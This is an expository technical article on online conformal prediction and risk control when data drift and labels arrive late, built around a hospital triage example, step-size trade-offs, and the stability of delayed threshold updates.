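# Risk control under drifting data and delayed labels

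## The setting: drifting data, a target error rate and late labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers, large enough to contain the correct one with a probability the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it starting in the late 1990s. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method beyond sets that miss the correct answer to other kinds of error, such as the share of a tumour that an image model overlooks.

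Both methods set a cut-off from a sample of past cases with checked answers, and both need future cases to resemble that sample. In deployed systems, they often don't, because patients, customers and fraudsters change over the months. The true answers that would reveal the change arrive late, only for some cases, or not at all. A common remedy is to correct the cut-off after each observed error, but the basic version needs each answer to arrive before the next prediction.

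### A triage model and its shortlist

Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic model in its emergency department. Patients arrive one at a time, and each arrival is one *round*. In round t, the model takes the patient's symptoms and measurements as input, and the system gives the clinician a shortlist of possible diagnoses. The true diagnosis, called the *label*, arrives after laboratory work and follow-up, at the end of round t + d. In this example, the delay is d = 30 rounds, and there are T = 7,000 rounds in total.

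The shortlist depends on a *score* for each diagnosis and a *threshold*. The model gives each diagnosis a probability, and the score is one minus that probability, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the diagnosis is a poor fit. If the model gives influenza 0.55, pneumonia 0.25, pulmonary embolism 0.12 and other conditions small probabilities, the first three scores are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.88. With a threshold of 0.80, influenza and pneumonia score low enough to enter the shortlist, but embolism does not. Such a shortlist is called a *prediction set*.

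If the patient turns out to have an embolism, the shortlist has missed the true diagnosis and the *loss* of that round is 1. The loss is 0 when the shortlist contains the true diagnosis. The *risk* is the expected loss, which here is the probability of a miss. A threshold of 1 never misses because it puts every diagnosis on the list, but such a list is of no use to a clinician. The hospital therefore accepts a target risk of α = 0.1, or 700 misses in 7,000 rounds, and wants the shortest lists that meet this target.

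### Setting the threshold when the data hold still

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard recipe for a classifier, *split* conformal prediction. It is named for the split between the data used to train the model and the data used to set the threshold.

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training. These form the calibration sample.
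2. Compute, for each of them, the score of the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 200, the position is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score. If there are no ties, 19 calibration patients have higher scores, and the shortlist would have omitted their true diagnoses.

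The recipe relies on *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. If the 200 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, the new patient's true score is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The shortlist contains the true diagnosis when that rank is 181 or lower, which has probability 181/201, or 90.05%, regardless of how accurate the model is.

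Ranks are no longer enough once losses can take values between 0 and 1. A patient may have several conditions at once, for instance, and the natural loss is then the fraction of them missing from the list. Conformal risk control handles this case by choosing the smallest threshold λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average loss of the calibration patients at threshold λ (the empirical risk) and B is the largest loss possible. The second term charges the next patient, whose loss nobody has observed yet, at the worst rate. For n = 200, B = 1 and α = 0.1 the condition becomes R(λ) ≤ 0.0955. With the miss-or-hit loss that allows 19 misses in 200, which leads back to the 181st score. Small samples run into the second term quickly: with eight patients it equals 1/9, already above 0.1, and the system has to list every diagnosis.

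The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues is short, and drift breaks only the step that uses exchangeability. If we also knew the new patient's loss, we could choose λ′, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all 201 patients is at most α. The new patient's loss cannot exceed B, so every threshold that passes the calibration condition also passes this test, and λ′ is no higher than λ. The loss is *monotone*, meaning it never increases as the threshold rises and the list grows, so the new patient's loss at λ is no greater than at λ′. The argument up to this point doesn't depend on the order of the patients. The collection of 201 patients determines λ′ regardless of who came last, and exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be the new one. Given the collection, the new patient's expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average over the collection, which is at most α by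 construction.

With drift, some members of the collection are more likely than others to be the new one. The plain average then becomes a weighted average, which can exceed α if the hard cases get more of the weight.

While exchangeability holds, the expected loss is only slightly below the target α. If patients are independent and the loss has no jumps at any particular threshold, the expected loss also stays above α − 2B/(n + 1), which is about 0.09 in the triage case. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

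The guarantee depends on monotonicity as much as on exchangeability. A loss that also counted needless tests on long lists would fall and then rise as the threshold increased. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove a weaker result for independent data when the threshold comes from a grid of m candidates and the most cautious candidate has an expected loss of at most α. The risk then exceeds α by no more than an amount of order √(log m / n). With 100 candidates, their bound on the excess is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration patients and 0.126 for 200, and the latter is larger than α itself.

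The 90% figure involves two averages, and both matter for a long stream. One is over possible calibration samples. A hospital has only one sample, and its coverage (the probability that the set contains the true label) depends on which sample it drew. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage. For n = 200 and α = 0.1 it is Beta(181, 20), with mean 90.05% and standard deviation 2.1 percentage points. About one calibration sample in twenty gives a true miss rate above 13.6%. At a miss rate of 13.6%, a hospital that kept the same threshold for all 7,000 rounds would expect about 950 misses instead of 700, even without drift. With 1,000 calibration patients, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses this beta distribution as the benchmark and measures departures from independent, identically distributed data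 by how far the actual distribution of coverage is from it.

The other average is over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups, 90% and 10% of the population. The sets always contain the true label for the large group and never for the small one, so overall coverage is exactly 90%. If the large group is adults and the small one is children, the shortlists satisfy the guarantee but omit the true label for every child.

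### How the data drift

If a nearby children's clinic closes and the share of children among arrivals rises from 10% to 40%, the miss rate also rises from 10% to 40%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but a patient with given symptoms has the same chance of each diagnosis as before.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish it from changes in the labels and changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In *label shift*, or prior shift, some diagnoses become more or less common, but each illness still looks the same. Suppose half the patients have influenza, which the shortlist omits in 4% of cases, and the other half have conditions that it omits in 16%. The overall miss rate is 10%. When the influenza season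 ends and influenza's share drops to a tenth, the miss rate rises to 14.8%, although the model does as well on each illness as before. In *concept drift*, the same input comes to indicate a different label. For example, a new strain of a virus might start with stomach pain, so that symptoms which used to indicate appendicitis now often indicate the infection.

Drift also varies in how suddenly it happens. If the hospital installs new triage software one night and nurses record symptoms differently from the next morning, the stream has a *change point*, with stable stretches on either side. An ageing population produces *gradual drift*. The difference matters for any method designed to restart after a change. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, point out that a stream can be split into separate, well-behaved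 streams if its change points are detected accurately, whereas under gradual drift the distribution may change after every instance, so no such split exists.

Drift affects the threshold only through the distribution of the true diagnosis's score. A change that leaves this distribution alone does no harm, and one that lowers the scores only makes the lists longer than necessary. The type of drift matters more for detection. A rise in the number of children is visible in the inputs the day it happens, but pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so only labels can reveal it. Drift can also be confined to one ward or age group, where it barely changes the overall miss rate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) treats such subgroup drift as a separate type.

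### When the label arrives

The simplest delay is a fixed one. It occurs in forecasting, where the outcome of a forecast for τ steps ahead is known only τ steps later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. Their τ equals d + 1, so the triage delay of 30 corresponds to a horizon of 31. When the system issues the shortlist for round t, the newest available label is from round t − 31.

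Medical follow-up is rarely so regular. Wang and Simeone (2026) use two looser models in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. In the first, each delay can take any value below a known maximum, so labels can arrive out of order and a method must allow for the worst possible order. In the second, delays are drawn independently from one distribution. They prove that any bound on a method's long-run error under the first model also holds under the second, though a method that uses the delay distribution may do better.

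Their random model assumes that the delay is unrelated to the diagnosis, which is doubtful in hospitals. If an X-ray confirms pneumonia within the hour while another condition takes weeks to establish, pneumonia will be overrepresented among the labels available at any moment. Prati and de Faria distinguish delays unrelated to the label or the model, which only make an estimate out of date, from delays that depend on the label, which bias it.

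Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria describe label availability as the product of two yes-or-no factors: whether the delay has passed and whether anyone supplies the label. If the hospital follows up a random tenth of its patients, the labelled patients still represent the rest, and the only loss is a smaller sample. If it follows up only the patients it admits, the model's recommendations affect which errors anyone discovers. Gomes and colleagues combine the two factors into four settings, from immediate and complete labels to delayed and partial ones, and describe the last as not yet thoroughly explored.

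As examples, Wang and Simeone cite patient follow-up, answers to open-ended questions, which people are slow to annotate, and online advertising, where a purchase may come up to a month after the user saw the item. Prati and de Faria add fraudulent card payments, which a dispute confirms weeks later, and loan defaults, which take months. Lenders also have missing labels, because an applicant they turn down can never repay or default.

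Even with a fixed delay, some labels arrive too late to use. In the triage stream, the labels for the last 30 rounds arrive after round 7,000, the final round. The long-run risk still counts those rounds, as Wang and Simeone's definition makes explicit.

### The blind period

Suppose the children's clinic closes just before round 1,001, raising the miss rate at the current threshold from 10% to 40%. The label for round 1,001 arrives at the end of round 1,031, so it can first affect the shortlist in round 1,032. Rounds 1,001 to 1,031 are the *blind period*, the d + 1 = 31 rounds in which no label from the new conditions can affect the output. If the threshold stays the same, the hospital expects 31 × 0.4 = 12.4 misses in those rounds, 9.3 more than the 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 expected at the old miss rate.

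The labels that arrive in the meantime belong to rounds 971 to 1,000, before the change, and on average three of the 30 are misses, which matches the target rate. A rule that relies on labels therefore can't detect the change yet, however it is tuned. Only making the lists longer than necessary before the change, or using evidence other than labels, could reduce the number of misses during this delay.

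The problem continues after round 1,032, because the system then has only one label from the new conditions, and that label has a 60% chance of being a hit. The 9.3 misses do not include any further misses that occur while the rule learns from the labels as they arrive.

Partial labelling lengthens the blind period further. If the hospital follows up one patient in ten at random, the first patient with a label after the change comes nine rounds later on average than under full follow-up. The expected blind period grows to 40 rounds and the expected excess to 12 misses. Gradual drift spreads the excess misses over more rounds without necessarily reducing their number. If the rise from 10% to 40% takes 300 rounds, the rate increases by a tenth of a percentage point per round. An ideal rule that cancels exactly the part of the rise that had happened 31 rounds earlier would leave the miss rate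 about 3.1 percentage points too high for most of that time, and the excess over the whole rise would again total roughly 9.3 misses.

Over 7,000 rounds, 9.3 misses raise the average miss rate by 0.13 percentage points, which few readers of an annual report would notice. But a patient who arrives during the blind period faces four times the accepted risk.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Whether a method has coped with such an episode depends on which of the following it claims to provide.

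- A *long-run guarantee* means that the average loss over the whole stream approaches α whatever the data; a rule that lists every diagnosis for nine rounds and none in the tenth satisfies it perfectly at α = 0.1.
- A *conditional guarantee* means that in each round, given everything that happened before, the probability of a miss is close to α, which rules out that trick.
- An *anytime-valid guarantee* means that a statement, such as an upper bound on the current miss rate, holds in all rounds at once with a stated probability, say 95%, however often the staff look.
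- A *hard quota* caps the running number of misses, for instance at 70 by round 700, and the cap must hold after every round on every possible stream.

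## Adjusting a threshold from each observed error

A guarantee for every round requires some assumption about the stream, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) points out, but a guarantee for the long-run average does not. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the standard method for guaranteeing the average, *adaptive conformal inference*, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It makes the sets larger after every miss and slightly smaller after every hit. For now, suppose the hospital learns every diagnosis at the end of the same round (d = 0).

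### Two forms of the update

Gibbs and Candès replace α in the split conformal recipe with a working level α(t), which starts at α and changes after each round:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − L(t)).

Here L(t) is the loss of round t and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss in the first round lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.0955, which moves the threshold from the 181st to the 182nd smallest of the 200 calibration patients' scores. Each hit raises the level by 0.0005. The system lists every diagnosis when the level is below 0 and none when it is above 1.

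The second form does without the calibration sample and moves the threshold r(t) directly:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η(L(t) − α).

The signs are reversed because raising the threshold lengthens the list, while raising the working level shortens it. If drift pushes the true scores above every score in an old calibration sample, adjusting the working level cannot produce a threshold between the highest calibration score and the one that gives the full list. Adjusting the threshold directly can produce any value in that gap.

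At α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so one miss offsets nine hits. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes the update as a gradient step on the *pinball loss*. This loss is 0.9 times the distance between the true score and the threshold when the score lies above the threshold, and 0.1 times the distance when it lies below. The threshold with the lowest expected loss is the one that 90% of true scores do not exceed.

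With η = 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.80, three rounds might go as follows.

1. The first patient has an embolism, which scores 0.88. The shortlist misses it, and the threshold rises by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to 0.845.
2. The second patient has influenza, which scores 0.45. That is a hit, and the threshold falls by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to 0.840.
3. The third patient's true diagnosis scores 0.82. It is on the list only because of the first miss, since the original threshold would have left it out. The threshold falls to 0.835.

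Seven more hits would bring it back to 0.80.

### Why the average reaches the target

The proof adds up the updates for rounds 1 to T. Each intermediate threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel (the sum *telescopes*) and only the first and last remain:

r(T+1) − r(1) = η × [L(1) + … + L(T) − αT].

Dividing by ηT gives

average loss − α = (r(T+1) − r(1)) / (ηT).

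The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided the threshold can't run away. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at a threshold of 1 or more the list contains every diagnosis, the loss is 0 and the next step goes down. The threshold can therefore pass 1 only by a single upward step from below, and it never exceeds 1 + (1 − α)η. Below 0 the list is empty, the loss is 1 and the next step goes up, so the threshold never falls below −αη. If it starts between 0 and 1, it can't end more than 1 + η away from its start, and

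|average loss − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT) = 1/(ηT) + 1/T.

Wang and Simeone give the same bound for scores between 0 and B, with B/(ηT) as the first term. Gibbs and Candès apply the argument to the working level and obtain a bound of (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT). For α(1) = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 7,000, this bound is 0.026, so the number of misses can differ from the intended 700 by up to 181.

The argument uses five conditions:

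- the scores have known limits;
- the loss lies between 0 and 1;
- the full set has loss 0 and the empty set loss 1;
- the step size stays fixed;
- each loss is known before the next round.

The bound holds for every individual sequence of patients, even one that an adversary picks after seeing each shortlist, and it involves no probability. It also holds if the hospital retrains the model or changes the score at any time.

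The equation before the bound is more informative than the bound itself because it gives the exact number of misses beyond αT, which is the threshold's net change divided by η. If the threshold starts at 0.80 and ends at 0.85 with η = 0.001, the stream contains exactly 50 misses too many, however the patients arrived. The equation also allows earlier misses to be offset by later patients. If the children's clinic closes and then reopens, and the threshold ends where it began, the total is exactly 700 misses. That total includes the children missed during the closure, but later patients have fewer misses because their lists are unnecessarily long.

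### Small and large steps

To compare step sizes, suppose that in calm periods the true diagnosis scores almost 0 for half the patients, and its scores for the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.80 then misses 10% of patients. When the clinic closes, the true diagnoses of all patients have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The miss rate at 0.80 jumps to 40%, and the threshold has to rise to 0.95 to bring it back to 10%.

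| Step size η | Possible misses in 7,000 rounds, starting at 0.80 | Usual range of the miss probability in calm periods | Rounds until half the excess risk is gone | Expected extra misses from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 to 900 | 9.5% to 10.5% | 346 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 620 to 720 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 34 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 692 to 702 | 5% to 15% | 3 | about 1.5 |

The second column follows from the proof and holds for any data. The other columns are approximate and depend on the assumed scores. The calm range is one standard deviation either side of 10%.

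With η = 0.001, the lists hardly change in calm periods, but 346 patients after the clinic closes, the miss rate is still about 25%. With η = 0.1, the correction takes only a few rounds, but the threshold keeps moving even when nothing has changed. Three misses in a row raise it from 0.80 to 1.07, and the next eight patients get the full list. Twenty hits in a row lower it from 0.80 to 0.60, where the next patient faces a 20% risk of a miss.

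*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) also finds that, for independent draws from one distribution, the coverage of individual rounds stays highly variable with a constant step but settles near 1 − α with a suitably shrinking one. However, as the step shrinks, the threshold adapts more slowly to drift.

The average miss rate doesn't show when the step γ is too large. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes a software package for these methods, shows intervals that swing more widely as γ grows while their coverage stays near the 80% target. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) counts how often the interval becomes infinite, the numerical equivalent of listing every diagnosis, and finds that this happens far more often at γ = 0.05 than at γ = 0.01. Starting from a working level of 0.1, three consecutive misses make the interval infinite at the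 larger step, compared with twelve at the smaller one. In one simulated series, γ = 0.05 produced 562 infinite intervals. The smaller step gave a finite interval that missed in only 53 of those cases, so roughly nine in ten of the infinite intervals were probably unnecessary.

Gibbs and Candès derive a preferred step size for streams modelled by a hidden Markov chain, in which the environment switches at random between unobserved states. Their bound on the mean squared gap between a round's miss probability and α is lowest near γ = √(2Δ), where Δ is the average change per round in the ideal working level. A step of 0.005 suits Δ = 0.0000125, a total change of about 0.09 over 7,000 rounds. Even in the most favourable case, the bound then allows a typical gap of seven percentage points. Later methods run several step sizes at once because users such as the hospital don't know Δ.

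Their experiments used γ = 0.005 and a 90% target. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage in windows of 500 trading days. Coverage at a fixed level strayed far from 90% on the four stocks they single out, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12. They also predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, sorted by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage at the fixed level dropped whenever the time zone changed, while adaptive coverage stayed near 90%. These results are good evidence that the adaptive method handles slow drift, but they are less informative about short failures, because ten extra misses in a row lower the coverage of a 500-day window by only two points.

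### Rolling Risk Control: other losses

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update to losses other than a plain miss. Their method, *Rolling Risk Control*, changes a number θ by γ(L(t) − α) after each round. The designer decides how θ affects the output, for example as a margin added to both ends of an interval. The proof assumes only that there are two limits, m and M. When θ is above M, the output must be the full set, with a loss below α, and when θ is below m, it must be the empty set, with a loss above α. If no loss exceeds B in absolute value, the average loss over T rounds is within (M − m + 4γB)/(γT) of the target α.

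The loss may rise and fall as θ grows between the two limits. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the sets grow, so the online method is less restrictive on this point. The condition on the full set still excludes some losses. If the loss also counts needless tests, the full list's loss may exceed α, and θ could then rise forever without bringing the loss down.

Because the step size is fixed, large corrections take many steps. To speed them up, Feldman and colleagues pass θ through a *stretching function*, such as e^θ − 1 for positive θ, so that the same step changes the margin more when θ is already large. This does not affect the guarantee for the average.

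One experiment by Feldman and colleagues uses video from a moving car. A neural network estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and the method puts an interval around each estimate. The loss is the share of pixels in a frame whose true distance lies outside the interval, and the target is 20%. They trained the network on 6,000 frames, tuned the settings on the next 2,000 and measured the results on 2,000 more, while the network kept learning.

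Average coverage matched the 80% target, but in 19% of frames the intervals covered less than 60% of the pixels in the central 50 × 50 square, where an obstacle straight ahead would probably appear. The team therefore added a second loss, equal to 1 whenever central coverage was 60% or lower, with a target of 10% and its own θ. The larger of the two corrections set the interval widths. Central failures fell to 9.9% of frames. The intervals widened across the whole frame, which raised coverage of the whole image to about 86% and left the image loss at 14%, well below its 20% target. The theorem for several losses allows this because it guarantees only that each average loss ends up at or below its target.

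### Meeting the target with useless lists

Nine full lists followed by an empty one meet the 10% target without using any information about the patients. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a version that puts all the full prediction sets first. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses the alternating version as a baseline, and its coverage error returns to exactly zero at the end of every cycle.

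The adaptive rule can produce the same output. If a poor model gives every diagnosis a score of 0.5, any threshold produces either the full list or an empty one, and the updates settle into a cycle of nine full lists and one empty list. A very large step size has nearly the same effect on a good model. With η = 10 and a threshold of 0.80, one hit lowers the threshold to −0.2. The next list is empty, and this miss raises the threshold to 8.8. Eight full lists follow before the threshold returns to 0.80. The long-run bound is tight at this step size, at about one miss in 7,000 rounds.

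In practice, it helps to start from a useful score and to check local coverage as well as the long-run average. The choice of score matters a great deal. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each stock's prediction error by its predicted volatility, local coverage swung much further from 90%, although the long-run guarantee still applied.

Set size is the simplest additional check. With 50 possible diagnoses, the useless system's lists have 45 entries on average. Counting entries requires no labels, so the hospital can do it every day even when diagnoses arrive late. However, *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that papers usually prove coverage but only measure set size in experiments.

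The pinball loss gives a more formal check. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* considers a stream in which every true score is 0.5. Over 7,000 rounds with α = 0.1, the useless system accumulates a loss of 630, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 accumulates none. The difference between a system's loss and that of the best fixed threshold is called *regret*. Liang and colleagues object that a single fixed threshold is a poor standard of comparison when the data drift.

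Checking the miss rate in the worst window helps only against crude versions. If 700 empty lists come in one block, any window inside it has a miss rate of 100%. If one empty list follows every nine full ones, every window of ten rounds contains exactly one miss, which is steadier than any honest method could manage. The average length of a run of misses, a measure that Feldman and colleagues use, has the same problem. It is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for independent misses at a 10% rate, and 1 for the nine-to-one pattern. They warn that 1 is not ideal, because it means that a hit always follows a miss. In their simulation, the largest step size produced this value and intervals that were too wide.

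Conditional coverage is a stricter test. Liang and colleagues add up, over all rounds, the gap between 90% and the probability of a hit given the past and the algorithm's random choices. The alternating system has a gap of 0.1 in each full round and 0.9 in each empty one, for a total of 1,260 over the stream. A hospital can't calculate this total because it doesn't know the true probabilities. If a check averages over the algorithm's random choices, a system can pass by drawing the full list with probability 0.9 and an empty one otherwise, which gives every patient exactly 90% coverage.

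*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that demanding more coverage can't close this loophole. If no single input has a positive probability, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for each input under every distribution is as uninformative as the coin. The hospital can therefore use conditional coverage to check particular groups, such as children or night arrivals, but it can't get a useful guarantee for each patient without making assumptions about the data.

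A good score and a daily check of list length together rule out the useless solutions in practice, but the long-run guarantee still doesn't ensure that the lists are useful. If drift makes the model worse, the miss rate can stay at 10% while the average list grows from three diagnoses to thirty.

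## The same adjustment when labels arrive late

In the triage stream, the system issues 31 shortlists before it learns whether the first one contained the true diagnosis. The hospital can keep one threshold for all patients and move it whenever a loss arrives. It can also keep 31 thresholds and use them in turn, so that the label for each threshold's last patient arrives before that threshold is used again. Under both designs, the average miss rate approaches the target whatever the data, but the two respond very differently when the data change.

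### One shared threshold

Wang and Simeone analyse the most direct extension of the update. At the end of each round, the system adds up the contributions of all the losses that have just arrived:

r(t+1) = r(t) + η × [sum of L(s) − α over the rounds s whose labels arrive in round t].

With a fixed delay of 30 rounds, the sum has one term from round 31 on, L(t − 30) − α. The delays don't need to be known in advance. If the laboratory returns 31 results in one batch, all 31 terms enter the sum at once, and with η = 0.01 the threshold can jump by up to 0.28.

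The proof is again a telescoping sum, but the delay changes it in two places. When the stream stops after round T, up to d labels are still pending, so the final threshold does not yet reflect every loss. Wang and Simeone therefore continue the update for d *virtual rounds*, in which the pending labels come in but no patients do. Each of the T losses has then entered exactly once, and

L(1) + … + L(T) − αT = (r(T+d+1) − r(1)) / η.

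The pending labels also let the threshold overshoot. Let B be the highest possible score, and let s be the last round before the threshold passes B. Every list after round s is complete, so every later loss is 0. But the labels of round s and of the d rounds before it may still be on their way, and each could be a miss that raises the threshold by η(1 − α). The threshold can therefore reach B + η(1 − α)(d + 1). By the same argument it never falls below −ηα(d + 1). If it starts between 0 and B, it ends at most B + η(d + 1) away from its start. Dividing by ηT gives

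|average loss − α| ≤ B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T.

For d = 0, this is the bound for immediate feedback. A larger step size η allows a larger overshoot, but each unit of overshoot then corresponds to fewer misses, so the second term does not depend on η.

With B = 1, η = 0.01, d = 30 and T = 7,000, the two terms are 0.0143 and 0.0044, which total about 0.019, or 131 misses. Knowing the starting point narrows the range. From 0.80, there can be between 617 and 747 misses, compared with 620 to 720 under immediate feedback, so the delay raises the upper end by at most 27. Ending the proof at round 7,000 and assuming the worst about the 30 pending labels would mean adding those 27 misses twice.

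The bound holds for any sequence of patients and for varying delays, as long as d is the longest delay. But every label must eventually arrive. A lost label drops out of the sum, so a system that can track only a limited number of pending patients needs a different update.

### Thirty-one interleaved copies

El Halabi and Brandt study a rule that links each round only to the round d + 1 steps later. In the triage stream, it reads

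α(t+31) = α(t) + γ(α − L(t)),

where α(t) is again the working level. Rounds 1, 32, 63 and so on form a chain that never involves the levels of the other rounds. Rounds 2, 33 and 64 belong to the next chain, and there are 31 chains in all. The label of round 1 arrives at the end of round 31, just in time for round 32. Each chain is thus a copy of adaptive conformal inference with immediate feedback, and the proof by Gibbs and Candès applies to it unchanged.

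That proof limits the gap between a copy's misses and the intended number to (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/γ, however many rounds the copy has had. If all copies start at the same level, adding up the 31 gaps and dividing by T gives

|average loss − α| ≤ (d + 1) × max{α(1), 1 − α(1)}/(γT) + (d + 1)/T.

The first term covers the distance between each copy's first and last level. It has a factor of d + 1 because, in the worst case, all 31 copies drift the same way. The second term accounts for one step of overshoot per copy and equals the second term of the shared threshold's bound. With γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the terms are 0.399 and 0.004, which sum to about 0.40.

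### How to read 0.019 and 0.40

The two step sizes act on different scales. With η = 0.01, a miss raises the cut-off on the scores by 0.009. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, and how far this moves the cut-off depends on how the scores are spread. In the triage example, the cut-off rises by 0.018 with scores from the calm period but by only 0.0045 with scores from after the clinic closed.

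Most of the gap between the bounds remains when both are put on the same scale. If the hospital moved one shared working level instead of a shared threshold, again with γ = 0.01 and a start at 0.1, the same proof would give a bound of 0.017. The copies' bound is larger because they can drift from 31 starting points.

Both figures are upper limits, and 0.40 is very loose. It covers the case where every copy's level climbs from 0.1 to 1, which would take about 900 hits in a row, but each copy handles only about 226 patients. In the harmful direction, a copy's level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.009, which corresponds to 10.9 excess misses per copy and 338 in total, or 4.8 percentage points.

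Actual gaps can be much smaller than the bound. El Halabi and Brandt simulated streams of 7,000 rounds with a 10% target miss rate and forecast horizons of 1 to 40 steps. When the forecast errors were independent draws from one normal distribution, the average miss rate rose above 11% only at γ = 0.128, where it did so at every horizon. At γ = 0.008 and a horizon of 30, the miss rate was therefore at most 0.01 above the target, while the bound allows a gap of 0.49. Independent errors are the easiest case, because there is no drift for the copies to follow.

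### Why a shared threshold can oscillate

When labels arrive late, the system adjusts its current threshold using the loss on a list it issued 31 rounds earlier. If the threshold was too low then, the late labels keep raising it even after it has reached the right value.

A simplified model shows when this matters. Let x(t) be the distance between the threshold in round t and the threshold that gives exactly 10% misses. Near that point, the excess miss rate is roughly proportional to the distance, so the average update is

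x(t+1) = x(t) − a·x(t − d),

where a is η times the slope, the amount by which the miss rate falls per unit rise in the threshold. The model replaces random losses with their probabilities and assumes that conditions hold still. It serves here as an illustration and proves nothing about a real stream.

The same recurrence describes gradient descent with outdated gradients, a standard problem in distributed computing. Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, give the condition for a family of methods that includes it: on quadratic functions, the iterates converge from every start exactly when all roots of a characteristic polynomial lie inside the unit circle. For the recurrence above, the equation is

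z^(d+1) − z^d + a = 0.

As a grows from zero, the system becomes unstable when a pair of roots first reaches the circle. Setting z = e^(iω) and comparing the sizes and angles of the terms gives a = 2·sin(ω/2) and ω = π/(2d + 1). The threshold therefore settles only if

a < 2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

The limit is 2 for immediate feedback and about 0.0515 for d = 30. *At Stability's Edge* (2019), which studies neural networks trained with outdated gradients, approximates the limit as π/(2d + 1), which also gives 0.0515 for d = 30. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler condition, a ≤ 1/(2d), which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For d = 30, it allows values up to 0.017.

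The threshold starts to overshoot when a is still well below the stability limit. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) treats time as continuous and finds that the iterates converge without oscillation only when a is below 1/(e × delay), or about 0.012 for a delay of 30. Between 0.012 and the stability limit of 0.0515, the threshold swings past the right value a few times and then settles.

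In the triage example, the slope is 0.5 in calm periods and rises to 2 when the children's clinic closes and all true scores lie between 0.5 and 1. With η = 0.01, a is 0.005 before the closure and 0.02 after it, so the model predicts a damped swing. The average path, with rounds counted from the closure, is as follows.

1. The threshold stays at 0.80 during the blind period, rounds 1 to 31.
2. From round 32, each new label raises the threshold by about 0.003. Half the excess risk is gone by round 56, and the miss rate reaches 10% around round 88.
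3. The labels that arrive next still come from rounds with too many misses. The threshold keeps rising until about round 119, when the miss rate is down to 6%, and then it drifts back.

The net number of extra misses is 15, the same as with immediate feedback, but the timing differs. Patients in the first 88 rounds have about 17 more misses than the target rate implies, and later patients have about two fewer.

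A step of η = 0.1 would correct the same change within a few rounds if feedback were immediate. With a delay of 30, a is 0.2, four times the stability limit. On the average path, the threshold climbs to about 1.8, and 109 patients in a row get the full list of diagnoses. The threshold then falls to about 0.67, where the list misses the correct diagnosis for two patients in three, before it climbs again. The limits on the overshoot still hold, so the threshold stays bounded, but it keeps cycling indefinitely. The long-run bound at this step size is only 0.006, or 41 misses in 7,000 rounds. A hospital that picked η by minimising the bound would choose a large step and get this cycle.

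Even in calm periods, η = 0.1 gives a = 0.05, which is barely inside the limit. A chance run of misses would set off oscillations that repeat about every 120 rounds and halve in size only about every 1,000 rounds.

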